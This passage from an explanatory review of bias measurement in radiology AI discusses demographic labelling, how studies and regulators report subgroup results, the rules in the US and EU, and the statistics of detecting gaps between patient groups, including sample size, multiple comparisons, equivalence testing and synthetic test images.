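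Some researchers infer a patient's race when it isn't self-reported. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) inferred it from country of origin, by matching World Health Organization regions to US racial categories. Under a scheme like this, a Black patient from France would presumably count as White. Any racial gap found with such labels may really be a gap between countries, which differ in scanners, hospitals and diseases.

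Software could also infer a patient's sex or race from the scan, since neural networks can recognise both in many kinds of image. It would rarely mislabel sex on chest X-rays but would make more errors with race, mostly for patients whose images look unusual for their group. A reconstruction model may do worst on those same patients, and the software would have put them in the wrong group before anyone compared the groups' scores.

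Image collections often don't record patients' race. Yang and colleagues tested the CheXzero model on five X-ray collections, and only the ones from Boston and Stanford record race. The other three cover more than 100,000 patients. Missing race data are harder to notice when a collection records race for only some patients. The Boston collection, for example, lacks race data for many emergency patients, who may well be sicker than other patients. Suppose a model misses disease in 10% of 800 Black patients whose race is recorded and in 25% of 200 Black emergency patients whose race is not. A study that counts only patients with recorded race would report a miss rate of 10% for Black patients, but the rate for all 1,000 is 13%.

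Researchers sometimes leave out a small group because its results would be too uncertain. This is statistically reasonable, but a finding of "no racial gap" then does not apply to the people left out, and a reader of the abstract may not realise that.

### What a category combines

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology* (2025), by the radiologist Paul Yi and colleagues, lists three main obstacles to measuring bias: varying definitions of demographic categories, incomplete demographic records, and inconsistent statistical definitions of bias.

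Many datasets have one field that may hold either sex or gender. For a transgender man, it could contain "female" from an old record or "male" from an updated one. A researcher can't determine his anatomy from either entry, because hormone treatment changes muscle and fat, and he may have had breast tissue removed. Such patients are usually too few to shift the average for women or men, but because the field doesn't identify them, nobody can check how well the software works for them.

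Race and ethnicity also get mixed. The 1997 US federal standard recommended separate questions about race and about being Hispanic or Latino, and a 2024 revision combined them. The same Hispanic patient can therefore count as White in one collection and as Hispanic in another, so the "White" groups in the two collections are not quite comparable. This alone could change the racial gap from one study to the next.

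A broad racial category can hide differences between the groups it combines. Most US forms count patients of Indian and Korean descent as Asian. If a model misses disease in 20% of Indian patients and 10% of Korean patients, and the groups are equal in size, the figure for Asian patients is 15%. If the model also misses disease in 15% of White patients, a comparison of Asian and White patients will show no gap. Finer categories would reveal the differences, but the estimate for each smaller group would have more random error.

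Ideas of race and ethnicity also may not carry over from one society to another, and people of mixed race add further ambiguity, Yi and colleagues warn, according to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*. A gap between Black and White patients in Boston is therefore a poor guide to the gap at a hospital in Brazil.

The team mainly proposes a consensus panel to set and update standards for reporting demographics. They also want datasets to include the scanner's make and model, and studies and vendors to publish the threshold at which an AI model classifies a scan as positive. In lung cancer models, the racial gap depended heavily on this threshold. The team also recommends sharing raw image data without each hospital's processing, which would help anyone testing reconstruction. They do not expect any one measure of fairness to suit every problem.

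### Race, or something more specific?

Doctors have argued for years over whether medical tests should take race into account. The best-known case is a 2009 formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. It uses the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle, and multiplies the result by 1.159 if the patient is Black.

The argument for the multiplier was that it made estimates more accurate. In the studies behind the formula, measured kidney function was better, on average, in Black participants than in other participants with the same creatinine level. An estimate that is too low can also harm patients, for example by leading a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug.

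Opponents pointed out that the formula adjusts everyone recorded as Black by the same amount, whatever their ancestry or build. The adjustment could also delay care. A result of 18 became 20.9, just above the cut-off of 20 at which patients in the United States could start building up waiting time for a transplant. In 2021, the main US kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race, together with wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, that depends less on muscle. The second marker seems to me the better half of that answer in principle, since a

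 better measurement reduces the need for any adjustment by race.

Using race to check a system is different from using it to calculate a result. A hospital can't find out whether its Black patients get worse images unless it knows which patients are Black. If the cause is that they more often go to clinics with older scanners, measuring their skin or body size will not reveal it. For explaining a gap, though, a physical measurement is usually more informative:

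| What researchers want to know | Variable that fits best |
|---|---|
| Does melanin degrade a photoacoustic image? | Measured skin tone |
| Does a CT denoiser leave more noise in larger patients? | Size of the scanned part of the body |
| Does an MRI network score better on smaller heads? | Head size |
| Is a patient at risk of an inherited heart disease? | The gene variant, with ancestry as a rough guide |
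| Do Black patients get worse images at this hospital? | Self-reported race |

Studies that record both kinds of variable can test whether a racial gap remains among patients with the same skin tone or body size.

### How often studies and products report sex and race

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed count for radiology products on the market in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. They found 545 published studies that tested 252 products.

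Sex was the best-reported characteristic. Excluding 92 single-sex studies, 366 of the remaining 453 (81%) gave the numbers of women and men, but only 59 of those also gave the product's results for each sex. Race or ethnicity appeared in 45 of the 545 studies (8%), and 12 of the 45 acknowledged that their patients came mainly from one group. Only eight gave both the number of patients and the results by race.

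Newer studies were slightly more likely to describe their patients, but not clearly more likely to give results by group. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference. Only one researcher did the search, so it may have missed some studies, though probably not enough to change such lopsided totals.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how much an overall figure can conceal. If a product's overall sensitivity is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

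$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. Walston and colleagues put in each group's typical share of all the patients tested. With women at 47% and an overall sensitivity of 84%, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. With Black patients at 9.8%, even a product with an overall sensitivity of 95% could be finding only 49% of their disease. These are worst cases and not estimates, but a study that publishes only the overall figure cannot exclude them.

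The other public source for US products is the summary the FDA releases for each device it authorises. Three reviews have counted how often these summaries report demographic information: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) and *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026).

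| Review | Devices or summaries | Information about patients | Analysis by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691, up to 2023 | Any demographics: 31 (4.5%) | Bias assessment: 60 (8.7%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Sex: 73 (43.5%); race or ethnicity: 26 (15.5%) | Not counted |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, from 2021 to 2025 | Not counted | Evidence on fairness: 130 (11.8%) |

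Reporting of race seems to be improving. Almarie and colleagues compare the 15.5% reporting rate they found with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023.

The trend in fairness evidence is harder to interpret. Salih and colleagues report that the share of summaries with such evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but they first excluded 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence of any kind. For the whole period, they report 25%, or 130 of the remaining 519. As a share of all 1,105 summaries, which the table uses, the figure is about 12%, and the yearly figures would presumably be lower too. Salih and colleagues also counted comparisons between clinical groups, so not all of the 130 concern sex or race.

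When a summary omits a figure, the company may still have run the test and shown the FDA data that the public has not seen. But a hospital choosing between products can't use data it can't see, and independent trials rarely provide the missing information. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to a registered prospective trial.

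Japan's public documents contain even less. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 approved products it covered. Three had results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a program for finding lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

### Figures for reconstruction

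None of these reviews gives a separate total for reconstruction, but Almarie and colleagues list every device from 2024, including three with "Reconstruction" in their names. One of the three devices' summaries gave the share of women among the people scanned, and none gave race.

Their list includes 11 MRI systems and five CT scanners when whole scanners are counted. Five of the MRI summaries included participants' sex, and one included race (16% White and 84% Asian). None of the CT summaries included either. The count is approximate because the AI in some of these scanners may do something other than reconstruction, and the list contains errors (the racial percentages for one surgical imaging system add up to 108%). These figures describe only who was scanned, so they do not show whether the images were equally good across groups.

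The way reconstruction software reaches the market helps explain the thin record. In the United States, regulators treat the software as part of the scanner's hardware and apply the existing rules for CT and MRI machines, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but were giving their own views, explain that most imaging devices only have to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many enter the market with a very general purpose, such as producing images of the whole body. Companies support that purpose with laboratory tests, sample images and overall ratings of image quality, and generally don't have to provide results for a particular diagnosis.

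Overall ratings can stay high even when readers find far fewer tumours. Delfino and colleagues describe a CT study in which three readers rated low-dose AI reconstructions slightly higher on average than standard-dose conventional images, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. But the readers found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on the AI images, compared with 159 on the conventional ones. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction together, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Still, ratings that did not reflect the 23 additional tumours missed would not have shown whether more were missed in women or in men.

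### What the rules ask for

Several of the relevant rules were still in draft or under revision at the end of 2025, so developers and hospitals need to check the current wording before relying on them.

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of its broadest guidance on AI-enabled devices, with a scope broad enough to include AI built into a scanner. The draft recommends that companies test performance in relevant subgroups, including by sex, race and ethnicity, and describe how well their data represent the intended patients. FDA guidance is not binding, so a company can propose another way of meeting the law.

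In the US, a 2024 non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". The rule does not apply to manufacturers as such. Since May 2025, it has also required these providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The old kidney formula is one such tool.

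Reconstruction software normally receives scanner data but not the patient's race, so this rule's duty to look for tools with such inputs probably would not cover it, even if race can be inferred from the data. The rule's general ban might still apply, but only if producing an image counts as supporting a clinical decision, which is debatable.

European Union privacy law gives special protection to data on health and on racial or ethnic origin, which is one obstacle to testing for racial bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must limit access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

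AI in a medical device is generally high-risk under the Act if the device needs an outside body's approval and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Diagnostic software will often meet this test, but for a reconstruction network inside a scanner, the answer may depend on whether it counts as a safety component. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and extending the exception for sensitive data to AI systems that aren't high-risk. A system's risk category would then matter less for bias testing, but hospitals that never recorded race would still have no race labels.

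Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, people who compile health data should document which groups are included, how they obtained the labels, and what is missing and why. Developers who use the data should report how their systems perform in the groups that matter for the intended use. The recommendations are voluntary, but they do not exclude reconstruction. If a public collection of raw MRI data followed them, researchers could compare image quality by race without scanning anyone new.

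## How many patients does it take to detect a gap?

Detecting a moderate gap in the rate of missed disease takes about a thousand sick patients in each group. With fewer, a study can easily miss a real gap, and can also find a large gap where none exists. The smallest racial groups in public image collections have far fewer sick patients than that.

### Sick patients needed per group

Suppose a model finds 80% of the disease in men and 75% in women. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a gap of this size four times out of five. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities, the number of sick patients needed in each group is

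$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.1875}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general version that also covers false alarms and groups of unequal size. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of patients:

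| Sensitivity in the two groups | Sick patients per group | All patients per group, if 10% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 10,900 |
| 0.80 and 0.78 | 6,500 | 65,000 |
| 0.80 and 0.79 | 25,600 | 256,000 |

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the number of sick patients in the smaller group limits what a comparison can detect. Even with an unlimited number of men, the study in this example would need about 590 sick women. Dividing patients by several characteristics at once makes the problem worse. According to *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic had enough patients for an adequate test, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

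### Three or four cases

CheXpert's smallest racial group, American Indian or Alaska Native, has 176 patients, and only about 35 of them are in the test set used by Wohlrapp and colleagues. If 10% of those 35 have a particular finding, there are only three or four cases, and each missed case lowers sensitivity by 25 to 33 percentage points.

Suppose there are four cases and the model's true sensitivity is 0.80. It will find all four 41% of the time, three of them 41% of the time, two 15% of the time, and one or none 3% of the time. The measured sensitivity can be 0.75 or 1.00, but not 0.80. If the model finds three of the four, a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from 0.30 to 0.95.

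*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the results for a group of a given size must be before a test can detect a disparity. By the same reasoning, a model that misses 20% of cases in everyone else would have to miss at least three cases in a group of four before a one-sided test at the 5% level could detect a difference. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulates an artificial gap of 0.15, which the test detected in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling an undetected gap in a small group "unresolved" and looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

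### Image scores and before-and-after comparisons

Gaps in image quality take fewer patients to detect, because every scan has a quality score whether or not the patient is sick. If PSNR varies among patients of the same sex with a standard deviation of 1.5 dB, detecting a gap of 0.5 dB takes about 140 women and 140 men. Du and colleagues tested 15 of each in every round of their brain MRI study. With that many patients, a single round would reliably detect only gaps of about 1.5 dB or more, three times the gap they reported from all five rounds.

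Comparing diagnoses before and after reconstruction in the same patients also reduces the number of patients needed, because only those whose result changes affect the comparison. If reconstruction changes the diagnostic model's answer for 5% of sick patients, detecting a shift of 0.05 in the sensitivity gap takes about 310 sick patients of each sex, while detecting a shift of 0.012 takes about 5,500. The CheXpert test set has about 510 women and 625 men with a finding that is present in 10% of patients. The experiment by Wohlrapp and colleagues was therefore large enough to detect the biggest shifts in the sex gap, which were about 0.05, but too small to detect a shift of 0.012, which is the median percentage increase applied to the mean gap.

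A study this size also exaggerates the small shifts it does detect. Under the same assumptions, a measured shift has to exceed about 0.026 to be significant. If the true shift is 0.012, every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true shift.

### The largest gap among several groups

Many studies report the difference between the best and worst groups. That figure is almost always above zero, even if the model treats everyone equally, because chance raises some groups' scores and lowers others'. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.80 in every group and each group has 100 sick patients. Chance then moves each measured sensitivity by about 0.04, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest grows with the number of groups:

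| Number of groups | Average largest gap, with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.16 |

CheXpert has six racial groups, or 24 groups when each is divided by sex and two age bands. The groups vary widely in size. The smallest racial group has four cases, so if its true sensitivity is 0.80, its measured sensitivity will be off by 0.16 on average. The largest racial gap would therefore typically be at least that big by chance alone. Women and men have more than 500 cases each, so chance produces an average gap of about 0.02 between them.

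This makes it misleading to compare the sex gap of 0.05 with the race gap of 0.07 that Wohlrapp and colleagues report on the original images. The race gap is well below 0.16, probably because some findings are more common than 10% and many patients had several X-rays, but it could still be largely noise from the small groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries of group differences are too high on average, and confirmed it for others by simulation. They recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance explains:

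$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \text{average of the groups' squared standard errors}$$

If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.80, the observed variance between groups averages 0.0032, which looks like a typical spread of nearly 6 percentage points. The average squared standard error is also 0.0032 (0.80 × 0.20 / 50), so subtracting it leaves a corrected variance of zero.

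A confidence interval for the variance needs a second correction. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals, draws repeated samples from the test data, and each draw adds noise to what the data already contain. In 1,000 simulations where all groups truly performed equally, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise, the interval contained it in more than 99% of the simulations.

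### Slices, folds and training runs

A brain scan can have more than a hundred slices, but they all come from one person. If the patient moved or has unusual anatomy, many of the slices will have similar errors. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, from 0 for unrelated slices to 1 for identical results. With *m* slices from each of *n* patients, the number of independent results is effectively

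$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The MRI test set used by Wohlrapp and colleagues had about 100 patients and 71 scored slices per patient, or about 7,100 slices in all. If ρ is 0.5, those slices carry only as much information as about 200 independent results, and treating them as separate patients would make the standard error six times too small. Wohlrapp and colleagues avoided this by combining the slices into one result per patient. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) kept only one X-ray per patient in their paper on *meval*, a set of statistical tools for comparing groups.

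Researchers who want to keep several images per patient can use a patient-level bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and include all of each chosen patient's images. They recalculate the gap for each draw, often 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This accounts for the similarity between a patient's images, but it can only reuse patients already in the sample. If the model found all four sick patients in a group, every resample containing any of them gives a sensitivity of 1, so the bootstrap interval for sensitivity has no width, while the small-sample formula gives 0.51 to 1.

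Cross-validation folds are not separate studies. In five-fold cross-validation, each network trains on four fifths of the patients, so any two networks share three quarters of their training data. The test patients all come from the same collection. If all five folds agree, the result is less likely to depend on how the data were divided, but the agreement is no evidence that the result would hold at another hospital.

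Repeated training runs can cause similar confusion. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, compared a model's breast density ratings with radiologists'. The agreement score was 0.647 ± 0.015 for White patients and 0.573 ± 0.020 for Hispanic patients. The ± figures appear to show the variation across five training runs tested on the same people. If so, they leave out the uncertainty from having few Hispanic patients, who made up 3.7% of the data.

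### One threshold for everyone

A shared threshold can create a gap in error rates even when a model ranks patients equally well in both groups. In this invented example, the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's scores are half a point lower throughout:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy patients | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average score, sick patients | 2 | 1.5 |
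| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Disease found at a threshold of 1 | 84% | 69% |
| False alarms at a threshold of 1 | 16% | 7% |

Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 would make both error rates equal.

Real models show the same pattern. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays. At a shared threshold, it found 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in White patients, with specificities of 89% and 94%. The AUROC was almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85. Here the model gave Black patients more positive results, so it missed a smaller share of their cases but raised more false alarms. The margin of error for sensitivity was ±6 percentage points with 1,164 X-rays of Black patients and ±2 points with 12,635 of White patients, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

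Sutariya and Petersen reproduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis on the Boston X-rays but found no significant difference in AUROC. They could have missed a moderate difference, though, because their test set had only about 35 "no finding" X-rays per racial group. Across chest X-rays and two other types of image, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant group differences in false-alarm rates in 478 of 524 comparisons, but significant differences in AUROC in only 234. Differences in score level probably explain much of this discrepancy. Statistical power may explain some of it, because false-alarm rates depend only on healthy patients, while AUROC also depends on sick patients, who are usually fewer.

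Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough patients in each one. With four sick patients in a group, the threshold that gives 80% sensitivity is close to a guess.

### Thirty-six tests

If no real effect exists, 36 tests at the 5% level produce an average of 1.8 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%.

Tests that share patients are correlated, which leaves the average at 1.8 but makes false alarms arrive in clusters. Wohlrapp and colleagues tested 12 findings with three reconstructors, using the same patients and diagnostic model throughout. The chance of getting eight or more false alarms depends heavily on how similar the tests are:

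| Relationship between the 36 tests | Chance of eight or more false alarms |
|---|---|
| All independent | About 1 in 3,000 |
| The three reconstructors always agree, the 12 findings are independent | About 1 in 50 |
| All 36 always agree | 1 in 20 |

Their experiment falls somewhere between the extremes. All eight significant changes widened the sex gap, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the changes may not be independent. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, eight independent changes would all widen the gap only once in 256 times. If the eight came from just three independent findings, and the changes within each finding always went in the same direction, all eight would widen the gap once in eight times.

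The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.14% for 36 tests. Sutariya and Petersen use the slightly less strict Holm–Bonferroni method, which relaxes the level after each significant result. At the 0.14% level, telling a sensitivity of 0.80 from 0.75 takes about 2,300 sick patients per group instead of 1,100. In the group with four cases, even missing all four would not be significant, because that would happen by chance 0.16% of the time at a true sensitivity of 0.80. Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an alternative by Cherian and Candès that uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds for many groups at once.

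Making fewer comparisons partly avoids this difficulty. Comparing every pair of six racial groups takes 15 tests, but Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with the patients outside it, which takes six. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Researchers can guard against this with preregistration, which means publishing their planned comparisons before they analyse the data. But preregistration doesn't add patients, and a fixed list can miss a problem nobody expected.

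Bissoto and colleagues used software to group X-rays by similar features instead of by recorded characteristics. The gaps between these groups were much larger, with sensitivity ranging from 0.10 to 0.98. But the software used the model's predictions to form the groups, and this created some of the gap. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the model had classified as positive, and its specificity was 0.02. A search like this can suggest which groups to test next, preferably in new patients.

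### Showing that groups are equal

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are equal. Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons for finding no significant gap: there is no gap, the test measured the wrong features, or the group was too small. In very large datasets, however, the usual test flags gaps too small to matter, as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out.

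Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that a meaningful gap exists and requires evidence against it. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest gap they would accept. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out the standard method, which uses one test to rule out a gap beyond the margin in one direction and a second test for the other direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The following invented results assume a sensitivity of about 0.80 and a margin of 0.05:

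| Sick patients per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equal within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.12 | No | Not shown |
| 1,500 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Yes |

The first two studies would both report "no significant difference", but only the second has evidence of near-equality.

Choosing the margin is a medical and ethical judgement that researchers have to make before they see the data. Singh, Xia and colleagues suggest using the inequality in current care as a guide to what is tolerable, though this would accept existing injustice. Equivalence testing also doesn't require fewer patients. If the true sensitivity is 0.80 in both groups, showing with 80% power that the two sensitivities are within 0.05 of each other again takes about 1,100 sick patients in each group. A study with four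 cases could show equivalence only if the margin were too wide to be meaningful.

### Pooling hospitals and generating patients

Combining data from several hospitals is the most direct way to enlarge a small group, but it can take a great many hospitals. If researchers used all 176 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in CheXpert for testing, they would have about 18 cases of a finding that affects 10% of people. Reaching the minimum of 590 cases would take about 34 collections like it. The mammography data used by Lu and colleagues came from 33 sites and 21,729 patients, yet only 1.8% were Asian and 0.7% were in the "other" category. Hospitals that don't record race can't contribute to a comparison by race.

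Pooling can also turn differences between hospitals into apparent racial gaps, as happened when Lotfinia and colleagues combined Boston and Stanford patients. Comparing groups within each hospital and then averaging the gaps avoids this, but the average can't include hospitals with no patients from one of the groups.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, tried generating X-rays of the missing patients instead. CompDiff is a diffusion model that represents age, sex and race separately and combines them, so it can use what it learned from older people, women and Asian patients to produce an X-ray of an older Asian woman. They used the generated X-rays to test one diagnostic model on 27 combinations of age, sex and race. They measured the diagnostic model's AUROC on the synthetic X-rays and on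 a small set of real ones, and compared each result with its AUROC on a larger real set, which served as the reference.

| Average error in estimated AUROC | Small real test set | CompDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rarest groups | 0.074 | 0.023 |
| Nine most common groups | 0.010 | 0.038 |

CompDiff reduced the error by 69% for the rarest groups, which had 6 to 47 real test images each. It also reduced the error for Asian women aged 60 to 80, who had 51. Their real test X-rays gave an AUROC of 0.878, while CompDiff's images gave 0.777, closer to the 0.783 from 211 reference X-rays.

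Part of the advantage comes from sample size, because the synthetic sets were as large as the larger reference set. Two other generators also had smaller errors than the small real test set on the rarest groups, at 0.030 and 0.037. The uncertainty intervals for the reference values in these groups averaged 0.095 wide, so the ranking of the three generators is uncertain. All the results come from one diagnostic model.

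Synthetic images can also give a precise but wrong answer. Generating more of them narrows the interval but doesn't correct mistakes in how the generator depicts disease. CompDiff's error of 0.038 in the most common groups suggests that such mistakes exist. The error was larger for the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients labelled healthy. On a synthetic copy of the whole test set, this rate differed from the real one by 9.7 percentage points, more than many of the gaps researchers are trying to measure. If the error were the same in every group, it would cancel out when groups are compared, but checking that requires real patients from each group.
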